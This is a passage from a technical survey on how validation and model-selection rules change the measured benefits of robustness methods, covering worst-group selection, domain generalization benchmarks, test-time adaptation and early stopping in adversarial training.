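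The test uses UrbanCars, a set of composite images for telling city cars from country cars. The background and an object beside the car each match the label in 95% of the 8,000 training images. Label, background and object define eight groups. Each of the two rarest groups has ten training images, in which neither the background nor the object matches the label. The validation set has 125 images from every group.

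One rule selects the variant with the highest accuracy on its worst group. The other weights the groups by their shares of the training data, which gives the rarest group in each class a weight of 0.25%. Both rules choose the hyperparameters and the checkpoint. With 128 pairs that change the background and 128 that change the object, the test results in percent were:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy, worst-group rule | Worst-group accuracy, weighted rule | Accuracy on the training mix, worst-group rule | Accuracy on the training mix, weighted rule |
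| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GRIT | 71.9 | 51.7 | 89.3 | 95.5 |
| Prediction consistency | 68.3 | 29.9 | 87.5 | 97.2 |
| ERM | 20.4 | 15.3 | 83.1 | 94.6 |

The order of the three methods by worst-group accuracy and the signs of both method effects stay the same, but the sizes of the effects change. GRIT's lead over prediction consistency grows from 3.6 points to 21.8, so the selection criterion determines whether the two methods look close.

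The chosen settings explain much of this. In 12 of 15 searches, the weighted rule picked the weakest available consistency penalty, which nearly turned the method off. The same objection applies to choosing a PGD budget by clean error. For GRIT, the weighted rule also kept later checkpoints, typically from between epochs 35 and 100, while the worst-group rule usually kept one from the first seven epochs unless the pairs varied only the object.

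GRIT's measured benefit over ERM under the weighted rule depends partly on the optimizer settings. Bai and colleagues fixed each method's learning rate beforehand and used it under both rules, and ERM's was the lowest they had tried. When they trained ERM with GRIT's optimizer settings, its worst-group accuracy under the weighted rule rose from 15.3% to 27.4%, and its accuracy on the training mix from 94.6% to 97.1%. Using the weighted rule to choose the learning rate as well would therefore probably have led to those settings. Against this stronger baseline, GRIT's benefit under the weighted rule is 24.3 points instead of 36.4. Under the worst-group rule, its benefit is almost unchanged.

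The rule also affected a design question, namely which pairs to collect. Bai and colleagues tried five ways of dividing 256 pairs between the two types:

| Background pairs | Object pairs | GRIT, worst-group rule | GRIT, weighted rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 256 | 0 | 56.7 | 49.3 |
| 128 | 128 | 71.9 | 51.7 |
| 114 | 142 | 71.7 | 52.0 |
| 54 | 202 | 67.9 | 42.8 |
| 0 | 256 | 43.8 | 44.0 |

The Spearman correlation between the two orders is 0.6. The swap at the top isn't meaningful, since the gaps are only 0.2 and 0.3 points. The fall of the 54/202 division is real, because it beats background pairs alone by 11.2 points under the worst-group rule but loses to them by 6.5 points (95% interval 4.8 to 8.3) under the weighted one. That interval covers only the randomness of training with these particular pairs and test images, but it's far from zero. Someone deciding which photographs to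 take would therefore reach opposite conclusions about that division depending on which rule they used.

### Are group labels in validation privileged information?

Methods such as JTT are designed to train without group labels because those labels are expensive. If their hyperparameters are chosen on a validation set with group labels, critics can fairly say that the methods still depend on those labels. The practice is still standard. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that all the methods it compares, including those that train without group labels, use group information for the final selection.

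A ranking of methods is fair if every method, including the baseline, gets the same group labels for selection, but it doesn't show what a user without those labels should expect. The table from Idrissi and colleagues suggests that such a user should expect much lower worst-group accuracy. ERM reaches 73.5% when group labels guide only its selection. The best method that uses group labels only in training, SUBG with selection by average accuracy, reaches 68.4%. Idrissi and colleagues conclude that group labels matter more for model selection than for training.

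That conclusion depends on average accuracy being the alternative. They didn't test worst-class accuracy, which recovered most of the loss without any group labels in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues. Group labels on the validation set are much more useful than average accuracy for selection, but on many datasets they add rather little over worst-class accuracy. *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment* (2025) uses worst-class accuracy to compare methods where no group labels are available. This seems the fairest choice for a method that claims not to need group labels, provided that the neglected group isn't a small part of a large class.

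Labelling a validation set can take a lot of work even though the set is small, because the number of images someone has to look at depends on the rarest group. CelebA's validation set has 19,867 images, about an eighth as many as its training set, but at CelebA's proportions, finding 100 blond men means labelling nearly 12,000 photographs. The rarest groups in UrbanCars are even rarer. Collecting 125 images of one of them by random sampling from the training distribution would take about 100,000 images, and the whole training set has 8,000. The balanced validation set in that experiment has an advantage mostly because it contains those images at all, and the weighted rule benefits from them too.

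Medical datasets often lack a large set of validation examples with group labels. In the *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, most validation sets have 200 images with two from each minority group, so accuracy on such a group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. The study also tried to produce group labels automatically by clustering heatmaps of the image regions that a model relied on, but this worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance. One method it covers, counterfactual knowledge distillation, has a validation score that requires an expert's time instead of group labels. A program changes each image just enough to flip the model's prediction, and an expert judges whether the true class has changed as well. The score is the share of images where it has.

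If group labels are available, using them only to choose among finished models may waste them. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) retrains a network's last layer on a set with equal numbers from each group, which can come from the validation data. On Waterbirds, with group labels available, Yang and colleagues measured a worst-group accuracy of 91.0% for DFR and 69.1% for ERM. A complicated method that needs group labels for selection should therefore have to beat DFR as well as ERM, since anyone able to select that method could have run DFR on the same labels. *ProME* (2026) combines retraining with selection. It trains candidates without group labels, refits the last layer of each on group-balanced validation data, and ranks them by worst-group accuracy after the refit. This ranks the models that will actually be used, which matters because refitting changes how the candidates compare.

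None of this helps with an attribute that nobody labeled. Yang and colleagues considered one attribute at a time and warn that reducing a model's reliance on one spurious feature can increase its reliance on another. For example, on UrbanCars, GRIT with pairs that varied only the background was right on 68.4% of the images where only the object was misleading, compared with 82.5% for ERM with the same optimizer settings. A validation set with labels for the background but not the object could easily have hidden that loss, because images with a misleading object would have been a small minority in every group defined by those labels.

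## Selecting for domains that were not seen in training

Selecting by worst-group accuracy requires validation examples from that group. In domain generalization, researchers train a model on several domains and test it on a new one, such as a hospital that supplied no training data. They can choose a variant using data from the training domains, which may not resemble the new one, or using labelled data from the test domain, which a real user wouldn't have. Relying more on the test domain for selection may increase a method's measured benefit, but it makes that measurement less useful to that user.

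### The three rules in DomainBed

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a benchmark that compares algorithms under three selection rules. It has seven image datasets, each with several domains, and holds out one domain at a time for testing. For each algorithm and held-out domain, they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings. They used 80% of each domain's data for training and final evaluation and kept 20% for selection. They ran the whole study three times with new hyperparameter settings, data splits and initial weights, training 45,900 networks in total.

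Training-domain validation pools the selection data from all the training domains and picks the model with the highest accuracy on the pool. This is ordinary clean validation, and it assumes that the test domain resembles the training domains.

Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation imitates the test by measuring accuracy on domains left out of training. With training domains A, B and C, it trains three models for each candidate setting, one on each pair of domains, and measures each model's accuracy on the remaining domain. The setting with the highest average accuracy is used to train the final model on all three domains, which is then tested. This method assumes that all the domains, including the test domain, come from a common distribution over domains. It needs more training runs, and it compares settings using models trained on one domain fewer than the final model.

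Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on validation data from the test domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz allow it 20 queries per algorithm, one for the final checkpoint of each hyperparameter setting, so it can't use test data to stop training early. They don't consider it a valid way to benchmark algorithms, but it helps in studying an algorithm that has no selection rule yet. Because of the query limit, its results can be too low as well as too high.

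### How the comparison changes

The algorithms differ in what they try to keep constant across domains. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for features on which one final classifier is optimal in every training domain. CORAL, MMD, DANN and C-DANN push the network's internal features towards the same distribution in each domain. Mixup trains on blends of images from different domains, and MLDG simulates domain shift during training. ERM is again ordinary training. The table gives average test accuracy (%) over the seven datasets, with the difference from ERM in parentheses.

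| Algorithm | Training-domain | Leave-one-out | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 |
| CORAL | 67.2 (+0.2) | 63.9 (+0.1) | 69.1 (+0.2) |
| Mixup | 67.1 (+0.1) | 63.6 (−0.2) | 69.0 (+0.1) |
| MLDG | 66.8 (−0.2) | 64.2 (+0.4) | 69.1 (+0.2) |
| MMD | 66.8 (−0.2) | 64.7 (+0.9) | 69.4 (+0.5) |
| DANN | 66.4 (−0.6) | 61.2 (−2.6) | 68.2 (−0.7) |
| C-DANN | 66.1 (−0.9) | 61.1 (−2.7) | 68.7 (−0.2) |
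| IRM | 66.0 (−1.0) | 62.9 (−0.9) | 69.2 (+0.3) |
| Group DRO | 65.5 (−1.5) | 61.8 (−2.0) | 68.4 (−0.5) |

The method rankings under training-domain validation and oracle selection have a Spearman correlation of only 0.30. Under oracle selection, IRM rises from eighth place to second, and MMD replaces CORAL in first. Five of the eight method effects keep their sign, while those of IRM, MLDG and MMD change from harmful to helpful. The rankings under training-domain validation and leave-one-out have a correlation of 0.59. Five effects again keep their sign, while those of MLDG and MMD become helpful and that of Mixup becomes harmful.

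Most of these differences are small. If the errors on the seven datasets are independent, the differences that change sign between training-domain and oracle selection have standard errors of roughly 0.2 to 0.4 points, so IRM's true lead over ERM with oracle selection, measured at 0.3 points, could easily be zero. The study's main conclusion was that no algorithm beats ERM by more than one point under any rule. Comparing algorithms selected by different rules would be much more misleading. IRM with oracle selection beats ERM with training-domain validation by 2.2 points, seven times its lead when both use the oracle.

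### Colored MNIST

Most of the reordering comes from one artificial dataset, Colored MNIST, which contains handwritten digits in two colors. The task is to tell low digits from high ones. Its designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so the digit's shape predicts the label 75% of the time in every domain. Color agrees with the label 90% of the time in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in the last.

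If the last domain is held out for testing, a model that uses only color scores 85% on the pooled training domains and 10% on the test domain, while a model that uses only shape scores 75% on both. Training-domain validation will therefore choose the color model, no matter how many shape models are among the candidates.

On Colored MNIST, all nine algorithms averaged between 51.5% and 52.0% over the three choices of hidden domain under training-domain validation. With oracle selection, ERM reached 58.5%, MMD 63.4% and IRM 70.2%. IRM beats ERM overall under oracle selection only because of this 11.7-point lead. On the other six datasets, it trails ERM by 1.8 points under oracle selection, compared with 1.1 points under training-domain validation. Without Colored MNIST, the rank correlation between the two rules rises from 0.30 to 0.87, and only MLDG's effect changes sign, from −0.2 to +0.1.

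Leave-one-out does even worse than training-domain validation on this dataset, with ERM scoring 34.2%. This may be because only two domains remain for training, so each cross-validation model trains on just one. If color agrees with the label 80% of the time in one domain and 10% in the other, a model that learns the color rule in either domain scores only 10% or 20% on the other, while a model that guesses scores 50%. Leave-one-out selection can therefore favor settings that barely learn anything. The same thing happens with the 90% and 10% domains. Guessing on two of the hidden domains and scoring 10% on the third would average 37%, close to ERM's actual result.

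Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, repeated the experiment with different strengths of color cue and label noise. They too found gains over ERM only when they selected on the test domain. They add that most papers proposing such methods, including the original IRM paper, selected this way.

Reusing published hyperparameters can also leak information about the test domain. In *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization*, Hemati, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reused IRM's published settings on Colored MNIST, including a penalty weight that jumps from 1 to 91,257.18 at step 190. With the reversed-color domain held out, ERM scored 14.0%, IRM 65.6% and their own best method 74.0%, just below the 75% achievable from shape alone. Training-domain validation would not select such a penalty, since it lowers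 accuracy on the training domains from 86% to 71% for IRM.

### Validating on an in-between domain

A possible compromise is to validate on a domain that is neither a training domain nor the test domain. Zhang and colleagues tried this with intensive-care records from different regions of the United States, using models to predict which patients would die in hospital. They measured AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, which is 0.5 for guessing.

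In one experiment, they added a false clue to the records, a copy of the outcome with some entries flipped. They flipped 0%, 10% and 20% of the entries in the three training regions, 50% in the validation region and 90% in the test region. The clue is useless in the validation region, so a model that depends on it does badly there.

With training-domain selection, ERM's AUROC in the test region was 0.305, and all seven robustness methods beat it, by 0.055 on average. Selecting on the in-between region instead raised ERM's AUROC to 0.678 and shrank the methods' average lead to 0.008. The better selection rule thus improved AUROC far more than any of the methods did. It recovered only part of the loss, however, since ERM's AUROC was about 0.87 when the false clue was absent.

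The advantage depended on knowing which way the shift would go. Zhang and colleagues also compared the two rules on the unmodified intensive-care records and on two chest X-ray tasks, with eight algorithms each. Selecting on the separate validation domain gave a lower test AUROC than the other rule in 19 of 24 cases, though the difference was usually smaller than the spread between repeats. For the X-rays, the validation images came from Bethesda in the United States and the test images from Alicante in Spain. A hospital left out of training isn't necessarily more similar than the training hospitals to the one where the model will be used.

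In *A principled approach to model validation in domain generalization*, Lyu, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) still use the training domains to select variants, but change the score. They prove that the smallest achievable gap between the feature distributions of seen and unseen domains can't shrink as the limit on classification loss gets tighter. They therefore use a score that is 80% classification loss and 20% a measure of how much the network's features differ between training domains. They also exclude the variants with the lowest classification loss.

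Their rule chose a better model than training-domain validation did for 7 of 12 algorithms on PACS (photos, paintings, cartoons and sketches), 8 of 12 on VLCS (photographs from four collections) and 9 of 12 on Colored MNIST. Average accuracy rose by 0.5 points on VLCS and 1.3 on Colored MNIST, but fell by 0.4 on PACS because the losses were larger than the gains. On Colored MNIST, the best accuracy with the reversed-color domain held out was still only 15.6%. The new score cannot replace information about the shift when the false cue works in every training domain.

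### Time series

*WOODS* (Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) applied DomainBed's procedure to time series, including brain recordings, phone sensor data and video. Three of its ten datasets are artificial two-class tasks in which a false cue's correlation with the label reverses in the test domain, much as in Colored MNIST. With training-domain validation, all nine algorithms averaged about 10% accuracy on these three datasets. With test-domain validation, ERM averaged 23.7%, IRM 54.1% and VREx, which penalizes differences in loss between domains, 54.7%.

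IRM's measured benefit therefore grew from 0.1 points to 30.4. But guessing would score 50% on these tasks, and using the reliable cue alone would score 75%. On two of the three datasets, IRM and VREx scored between 49.7% and 52.7%, so random guessing would have shown nearly the same benefit over ERM. The oracle had mostly selected models that ignored the false cue without learning the reliable one.

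On five real datasets, access to the test domain didn't favor the methods over ERM. Oracle selection applied only to the settings, and each run kept the checkpoint that did best on the training domains. ERM rose from 66.4% to 68.3%. IRM and VREx improved by less, so their deficits relative to ERM grew from 3.8 to 5.1 points and from 6.8 to 7.7 points. Only one of the eight method effects changed sign, from −0.2 to +0.5.

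For a dataset of emotions in conversation, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues also compared selection by average accuracy across domains with selection by accuracy in the worst domain. IRM's effect was −1.8 points with average selection and +2.6 points with worst-domain selection. Both figures are within about one standard error of zero, so this is weak evidence of a reversal.

### What an oracle result is worth

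Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much oracle selection adds to test accuracy. On two large datasets, each with its domains divided into two groups, oracle selection beat training-domain validation by 0.07, 0.49, 0.82 and 1.26 points. This advantage is as large as the differences between algorithms in DomainBed.

The oracle's advantage shrinks if one setting must be used for several test domains, since a setting that happens to suit one may not suit the others. When Yu and colleagues used the oracle to choose a single setting for three test domains, its advantage fell by between 35% and 79%. They recommend testing every model on several domains even in studies that select on training domains, because researchers may have narrowed the search range after seeing test results.

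Pretraining can also give a model information about the test domain. On Office-Home, a dataset of everyday objects in four visual styles, retraining only the last layer of a pretrained network gave 67.9% accuracy, and retraining the whole network gave 65.5%. Much of the test accuracy therefore came from the ImageNet photographs used in pretraining, some of which resemble the test images. Yu and colleagues reran ten algorithms with pretraining that used no labels and, on the larger datasets, with two test domains at once. RSC moved from seventh to second. This change in ranking came from training new models, so it isn't evidence about selection rules.

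Anyone with enough labelled test-domain data for oracle selection could also train on it. Zhang and colleagues' best transferred model detected pneumonia in the Spanish X-rays with an AUROC of 0.756, while ordinary training on that hospital's own images reached 0.841. An oracle result mainly shows that the pool contains a good variant. It predicts performance in deployment only for someone who has labels from the new domain but too few to train on.

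### Adapting to test data without labels

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, using the incoming inputs but no labels. One such method, TENT, adjusts part of the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, making them more confident. These methods have learning rates and other settings, but without labels a user can't measure which values give the highest accuracy on the new data.

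Cygert, Sójka and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms*, compared seven methods on five image datasets. They tried 8 settings for most methods and 16 for SAR and EATA, two relatives of TENT that filter out unreliable images. Five of their selection rules use no test labels:

- accuracy on the original, clean data after adaptation
- accuracy on another benchmark
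- lowest entropy
- consistency, or how well predictions agree across altered copies of an image
- density, or how tightly images with similar predictions cluster together

They also tried selection with 100 labelled test images and with all the test labels. The table gives accuracy in percent on corrupted ImageNet images, where the model without adaptation scores 18.0%. AdaContrast trains the network to treat altered copies of an image alike, and MEMO adapts to each image separately and then resets the model.

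| Method | Clean accuracy | Other benchmark | Entropy | Consistency | Density | 100 labels | Oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EATA | 28.9 | 14.6 | 2.0 | 23.4 | 19.3 | 32.3 | 36.0 |
| AdaContrast | 33.3 | 31.8 | 33.3 | 3.9 | 31.8 | 31.8 | 33.3 |
| TENT | 28.0 | 31.1 | 1.5 | 29.8 | 28.0 | 30.3 | 31.4 |
| SAR | 27.1 | 28.7 | 8.4 | 31.2 | 27.1 | 30.9 | 31.3 |
| MEMO | 24.2 | 23.9 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 23.4 | 23.6 | 25.0 |

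With oracle selection, all five methods improve on the unadapted model, and EATA ranks first with a gain of 18.0 points. With settings from another benchmark, EATA ranks last and scores 3.4 points below the unadapted model. Of the 25 results obtained without test labels, 5 are below the unadapted model. The unadapted model has no settings to choose here, so an unlucky choice of baseline variant cannot explain these results.

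The pattern is similar across the five datasets. EATA has the second-best average rank with oracle selection, but TENT, which is sixth, overtakes it under four of the five label-free rules. MEMO rises from fourth to first or second. Its resets prevent errors from accumulating, so a poor setting does little harm, but it is about ten times slower than the others.

Entropy fails as a selection score for TENT, EATA and SAR because they already minimize it, and the model with the lowest entropy can be one that confidently assigns every image to the same class. Cygert and colleagues suggest choosing these methods by consistency, and choosing methods that train for consistency by density. Accuracy with this pairing was usually within a few points of the oracle's, but they found the pairing by looking at test accuracy, so it also depends on test labels. It also failed in a longer test that repeated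 the test images ten times, where AdaContrast's accuracy with density selection fell to 7.4% on one dataset.

Selecting by clean accuracy rarely picked the best setting, but it reliably excluded the collapsed models. Selecting with 100 labeled test images usually came within one point of the oracle, though EATA fell 3.7 points short on the corrupted ImageNet images. The 100-label column is the most relevant one in the table for a user who can label that many images after deployment. On another dataset, only AdaContrast beat the unadapted model, even with oracle selection.

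### Recent cases, including language models

A high selection-change rate can matter very little in practice. *Medical Image Segmentation* (2026) adapts large pretrained models to outline polyps, skin lesions and breast tumors. It chose settings by validation on familiar data, then checked which would have been best on unfamiliar datasets. In five of six searches, the chosen setting was not the best on at least one unfamiliar dataset, but two of these differences, 0.005 and 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1, were within the noise. The chosen learning rate had the best average of the four over three unfamiliar polyp datasets, at 0.757 against 0.744 for the runner-up. The selection-change rate also tends to rise with the number of datasets, because a disagreement on any one of them counts as a change.

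*Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) reports a similar check on a classifier that screens text for language models. The paper compares the F1 scores of two checkpoints on six tasks, the one with the best validation score and the one with the best test score. F1 combines precision with the share of harmful texts found. The difference was at most 0.0002 on jailbreak attempts, including those from a different source, and 0.019 on toxic text. The toxicity gap is larger relative to the classifier's F1 there, which was only 0.288. All the candidates were checkpoints of one model, so searching over different settings could produce larger gaps.

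A language model's validation loss measures how well it predicts the next piece of text, which may be a poor guide to the quality of its answers. *SuperValid* (2026) finds ordinary validation loss unreliable for predicting a model's abilities, particularly under distribution shift. It replaces the usual validation text with synthetic text that covers the knowledge behind groups of benchmarks but leaves out the features specific to each benchmark. Loss on this text tracked ability consistently across model designs and sizes. The method still depends on knowing which abilities the benchmarks test, so its success on those benchmarks is weaker evidence about uses they don't cover.

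A selection rule that beats validation loss may still be no better than keeping the last checkpoint. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats these two comparisons as separate questions. Keeping the last checkpoint requires no validation data, which makes it a useful baseline for any rule meant to predict performance on an unfamiliar domain.

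## Choosing when to stop adversarial training

Keeping the last checkpoint is often a bad choice in adversarial training, although it is a sensible default in much of deep learning, where test error usually levels off or keeps falling as training continues. Error under attack can rise through the later part of a run while clean error still falls, so validating on clean data and validating under attack can lead to different checkpoints.

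### An attack inside the training loop

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimize the average loss after the most damaging allowed change to each image:

min_θ (1/n) Σᵢ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} ℓ( f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ )

The inner maximum is the per-example worst case, W′, taken over every change δ within the budget ε instead of over a short list of faults. The usual budget of 8/255 lets each color value in the image change by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. Some studies limit the overall length of the change instead. Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, so training approximates it with the PGD attack described earlier. Since PGD can miss the worst change, the error under attack, or robust error, is a lower bound on the true worst case.

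A run of 200 epochs produces 200 checkpoints, each a variant with its own clean and robust error. Scoring them all takes little computation compared with training, because attacking 1,000 validation images takes about 2% of the attack computation in one epoch on 50,000 training images.

### Robust overfitting

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and cut the learning rate tenfold after epochs 100 and 150. Robust test error dropped to 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then climbed to 51.4% by the end, while robust error on the training images kept falling. They named this pattern robust overfitting and found it in every setting they tried. The table gives some of their test errors in percent. "Best" is the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error, and "final" is the average of the last five epochs.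 FGSM is a single-step attack, and TRADES is a 2019 method that adds a penalty to the clean loss for predictions that change under attack.

| Dataset and training | Robust error, best | Robust error, final | Clean error, best | Clean error, final |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SVHN (house numbers), PGD | 39.0 | 45.6 | 10.2 | 10.0 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 43.2 | 51.4 | 13.9 | 13.4 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 45.0 | 50.6 | 15.9 | 15.0 |
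| CIFAR-10, FGSM | 53.7 | 59.8 | 13.6 | 12.4 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 71.9 | 78.6 | 47.3 | 45.9 |
| ImageNet, PGD | 62.7 | 85.5 | 37.0 | 50.5 |

In 8 of the 12 settings Rice and colleagues tested, clean error was 0.2 to 1.4 points lower at the end of training than at the best robust checkpoint, so clean validation would select the later checkpoint. On CIFAR-10 with PGD, choosing it raises clean accuracy by half a point but lowers robust accuracy by 8.2 points. ImageNet is an exception. When they continued training ImageNet models that another group had released, both clean and robust error got much worse, so clean validation would also have selected the earlier checkpoint.

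Changing the training recipe did not remove robust overfitting. It still occurred with smoother learning-rate schedules, and their best checkpoints were worse than those from the schedule with sudden cuts. Doubling the width of the network lowered the best robust error to 41.8%, but the final error was still 7 points higher. Penalties on large weights, and augmentations that mask or blend images, did no better at the end of training than plain PGD training with early stopping. Only extra unlabeled images combined with early stopping gave a clear improvement.

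### The TRADES comparison

TRADES had a published robust error of 43.4% on CIFAR-10, which researchers regarded as a substantial improvement on PGD training. Rice and colleagues trained the same architecture with plain PGD, kept the checkpoint with the lowest robust test error and measured 42.3% under the same attack. Their own version of the attack was slightly stronger and gave 43.2% for PGD and 45.0% for TRADES. The effect of TRADES on robust error, in percentage points, depends on which checkpoints represent the two methods:

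| PGD checkpoint | TRADES checkpoint | PGD error | TRADES error | Effect of TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last | Last | 51.4 | 50.6 | −0.8 |
| Best | Best | 43.2 | 45.0 | +1.8 |
| Last | Best | 51.4 | 45.0 | −6.4 |

The large benefit appears only in the last row, where TRADES stops early and its baseline doesn't. The original comparison had this flaw, since the TRADES code stopped one epoch after cutting the learning rate, while the original PGD study trained for 200 epochs without early stopping. The claimed advance disappeared when both methods used the same stopping rule.

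Rice and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that early stopping can match the gains of virtually all recent improvements on PGD training. Their detailed comparison is with TRADES, but *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) reports that two separate benchmarks from the same year also supported the broader claim.

Pang and colleagues were puzzled by the result, because TRADES had stopped early too and still lost. They compared the settings in 21 papers on adversarial training and found that the papers differed in much more than stopping. The number of epochs ranged from 30 to 300, only two papers stopped training early, and weight decay took three different values. The TRADES code used a weight decay of 0.0002, while Rice and colleagues used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues trained both methods at both values, keeping the checkpoint with the best accuracy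 under a ten-step PGD attack. They then tested with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. Accuracies are in percent:

| Weight decay | PGD, clean | PGD, AutoAttack | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0002 | 86.1 | 48.7 | 84.5 | 50.9 |
| 0.0005 | 86.1 | 52.2 | 84.0 | 53.8 |

With equal weight decay, TRADES is more robust by 2.2 or 1.6 points. It falls behind by 1.3 points only if it keeps the weight decay of its original code while PGD uses the better value. So the 2020 reversal itself resulted partly from unequal settings. TRADES is more robust, but by much less than the original comparison suggested, and its clean accuracy is about two points lower.

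Weight decay is also a setting that clean validation can't choose. For PGD, clean test accuracy is 86.14% with a weight decay of 0.0002 and 86.07% with the other value. If validation results matched these test results, clean validation would pick 0.0002, which is 3.5 points less accurate under AutoAttack.

### Which data picks the checkpoint

Rice and colleagues chose the best checkpoints in the TRADES comparison by test error. They point out that this leaks test information, and they attribute the best published TRADES result to the same practice. To measure the effect, they held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images, trained a smaller network on the rest and chose its checkpoint by robust error on the held-out images. That checkpoint had a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the checkpoint that did best on the test set.

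The small difference is a little surprising, because an error rate near 47% on 1,000 images has a standard error of 1.6 points. But all checkpoints are tested on the same images, so much of the sampling noise cancels when comparing them, and the rise in error from robust overfitting is large enough to detect despite the remaining noise. Choosing checkpoints on test data probably didn't create the main result, but it is still a poor way to compare methods whose scores differ by a few tenths of a point. A held-out set avoids the problem with almost no downside.

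Some later benchmarks use robust validation as a fixed rule for choosing checkpoints. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) compare PGD training with 19 methods that need less computation. They hold out 1,000 images for each CIFAR dataset and 2,000 for Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, and keep the checkpoint with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. Other studies report both the best and the last checkpoint. *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025) does this for its own method and four others, including PGD and TRADES. Its method is the most robust at both checkpoints on all three datasets, and its robustness differs little between the two checkpoints. Under AutoAttack, it beats the best rival by 0.40, 1.96 and 2.17 points.

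Reporting both the best and last checkpoints is worthwhile because the best shows how robust a method can be with validation under attack, and the last shows what happens without it. A method that improves only the last checkpoint is a substitute for early stopping. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) makes the related complaint that much of the work on robust overfitting offers heuristics for reducing it rather than improvements to adversarial training.

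Overfitting isn't always the cause of a gap between the best and last checkpoints, though. When Rice and colleagues trained with extra unlabeled images, they measured a best robust error of 40.2% and a final average of 47.1%, but robust error varied by several points between epochs without a clear upward trend. This variation is far larger than sampling noise on 10,000 test images, so the checkpoints differed in robustness. Here robust validation helps by avoiding a bad epoch.

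### Does the 2020 conclusion still hold?

Robust overfitting is still a problem. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) calls it a central failure mode that early stopping and weight averaging only partly relieve, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) lists several competing explanations. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds it milder at an attack budget of 2/255 than at the larger budgets researchers commonly use, so the choice of checkpoint should matter less at 2/255.

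The claim that early-stopped PGD training matches newer methods has held up less well. In Pan and Yao's benchmark, plain PGD training reaches 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, even with its checkpoint chosen by robust validation, and 15 of the 19 methods that need less compute beat it (one by only 0.01 points). Averaging the network's parameters over the course of training raises PGD's accuracy to 50.5%, and then none of the 19 beats it. The averaged version is the fair baseline because the benchmark also averages the other methods' parameters, so a comparison with plain PGD would wrongly make most of them look better than PGD training.

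Even the benefit of averaging depends on the baseline. Averaging adds 6.2 points to Pan and Yao's baseline, but the result is only 2.0 points above the 48.5% that Pang and colleagues reached with plain PGD on a similar network. Pang and colleagues drop the learning rate suddenly near the end of training, while Pan and Yao lower it smoothly. This may explain part of the difference between the baselines, given what Rice and colleagues found about smoother schedules.

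Early stopping alone is no longer enough for a strong baseline, but PGD with robust validation and averaging is hard to beat. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) reports a method that needs less compute, ties with this baseline on CIFAR-10, and leads it by 0.25 points on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 on Tiny-ImageNet. Those leads are much smaller than the error that an unmatched checkpoint can introduce.

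Pan studies a different failure, catastrophic overfitting, which affects training with single-step attacks. The network learns to resist the attack used in training but loses its robustness to stronger ones, often within one epoch. In one run, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11% within 100 batches while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%, so clean validation would have favored the network after the collapse. Robust overfitting is slower and appears under the same attack used in training, so a stronger attack on the training images won't reveal it.

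Pan uses the robust validation score both to pick a checkpoint and to intervene during training. If accuracy under attack falls more than 8 points below its best value, the program replaces the current parameters with their running average. Two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without this step and none of four collapsed with it, though Pan notes that four runs without a collapse can't rule out a collapse rate as high as 53%.

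### How much clean accuracy to give up

Selecting by robust validation can lower clean accuracy when the pool includes different methods or settings, and not just neighboring checkpoints. On CIFAR-100, the method with the highest clean accuracy in Pan and Yao's benchmark scores 66.8% on clean images and 18.8% under AutoAttack. PGD with averaging scores 57.6% and 26.9%, so it gives up 9.2 points of clean accuracy for 8.1 points of robust accuracy. Which is better depends on how often attacks occur. The trade-off doesn't hold for every pair, since plain FGSM training does worse than averaged PGD on both measures.

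Two studies make this choice by capping the loss of clean accuracy, much like the cap defined earlier. Duesterwald, Murthi and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Hyperparameter Landscape of Adversarial Robustness*, tuned adversarial training for the greatest robustness within a set limit on lost accuracy. They found no settings that worked well everywhere, which is a reason to tune again for each task. *Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) applies a similar rule to two kinds of attack, one developed on a substitute model and one that repeatedly queries the target. Its search tries 100 settings and scores each by clean accuracy and by the lower of its two robust accuracies. It then selects the most robust setting that loses no more than 5% of clean accuracy.

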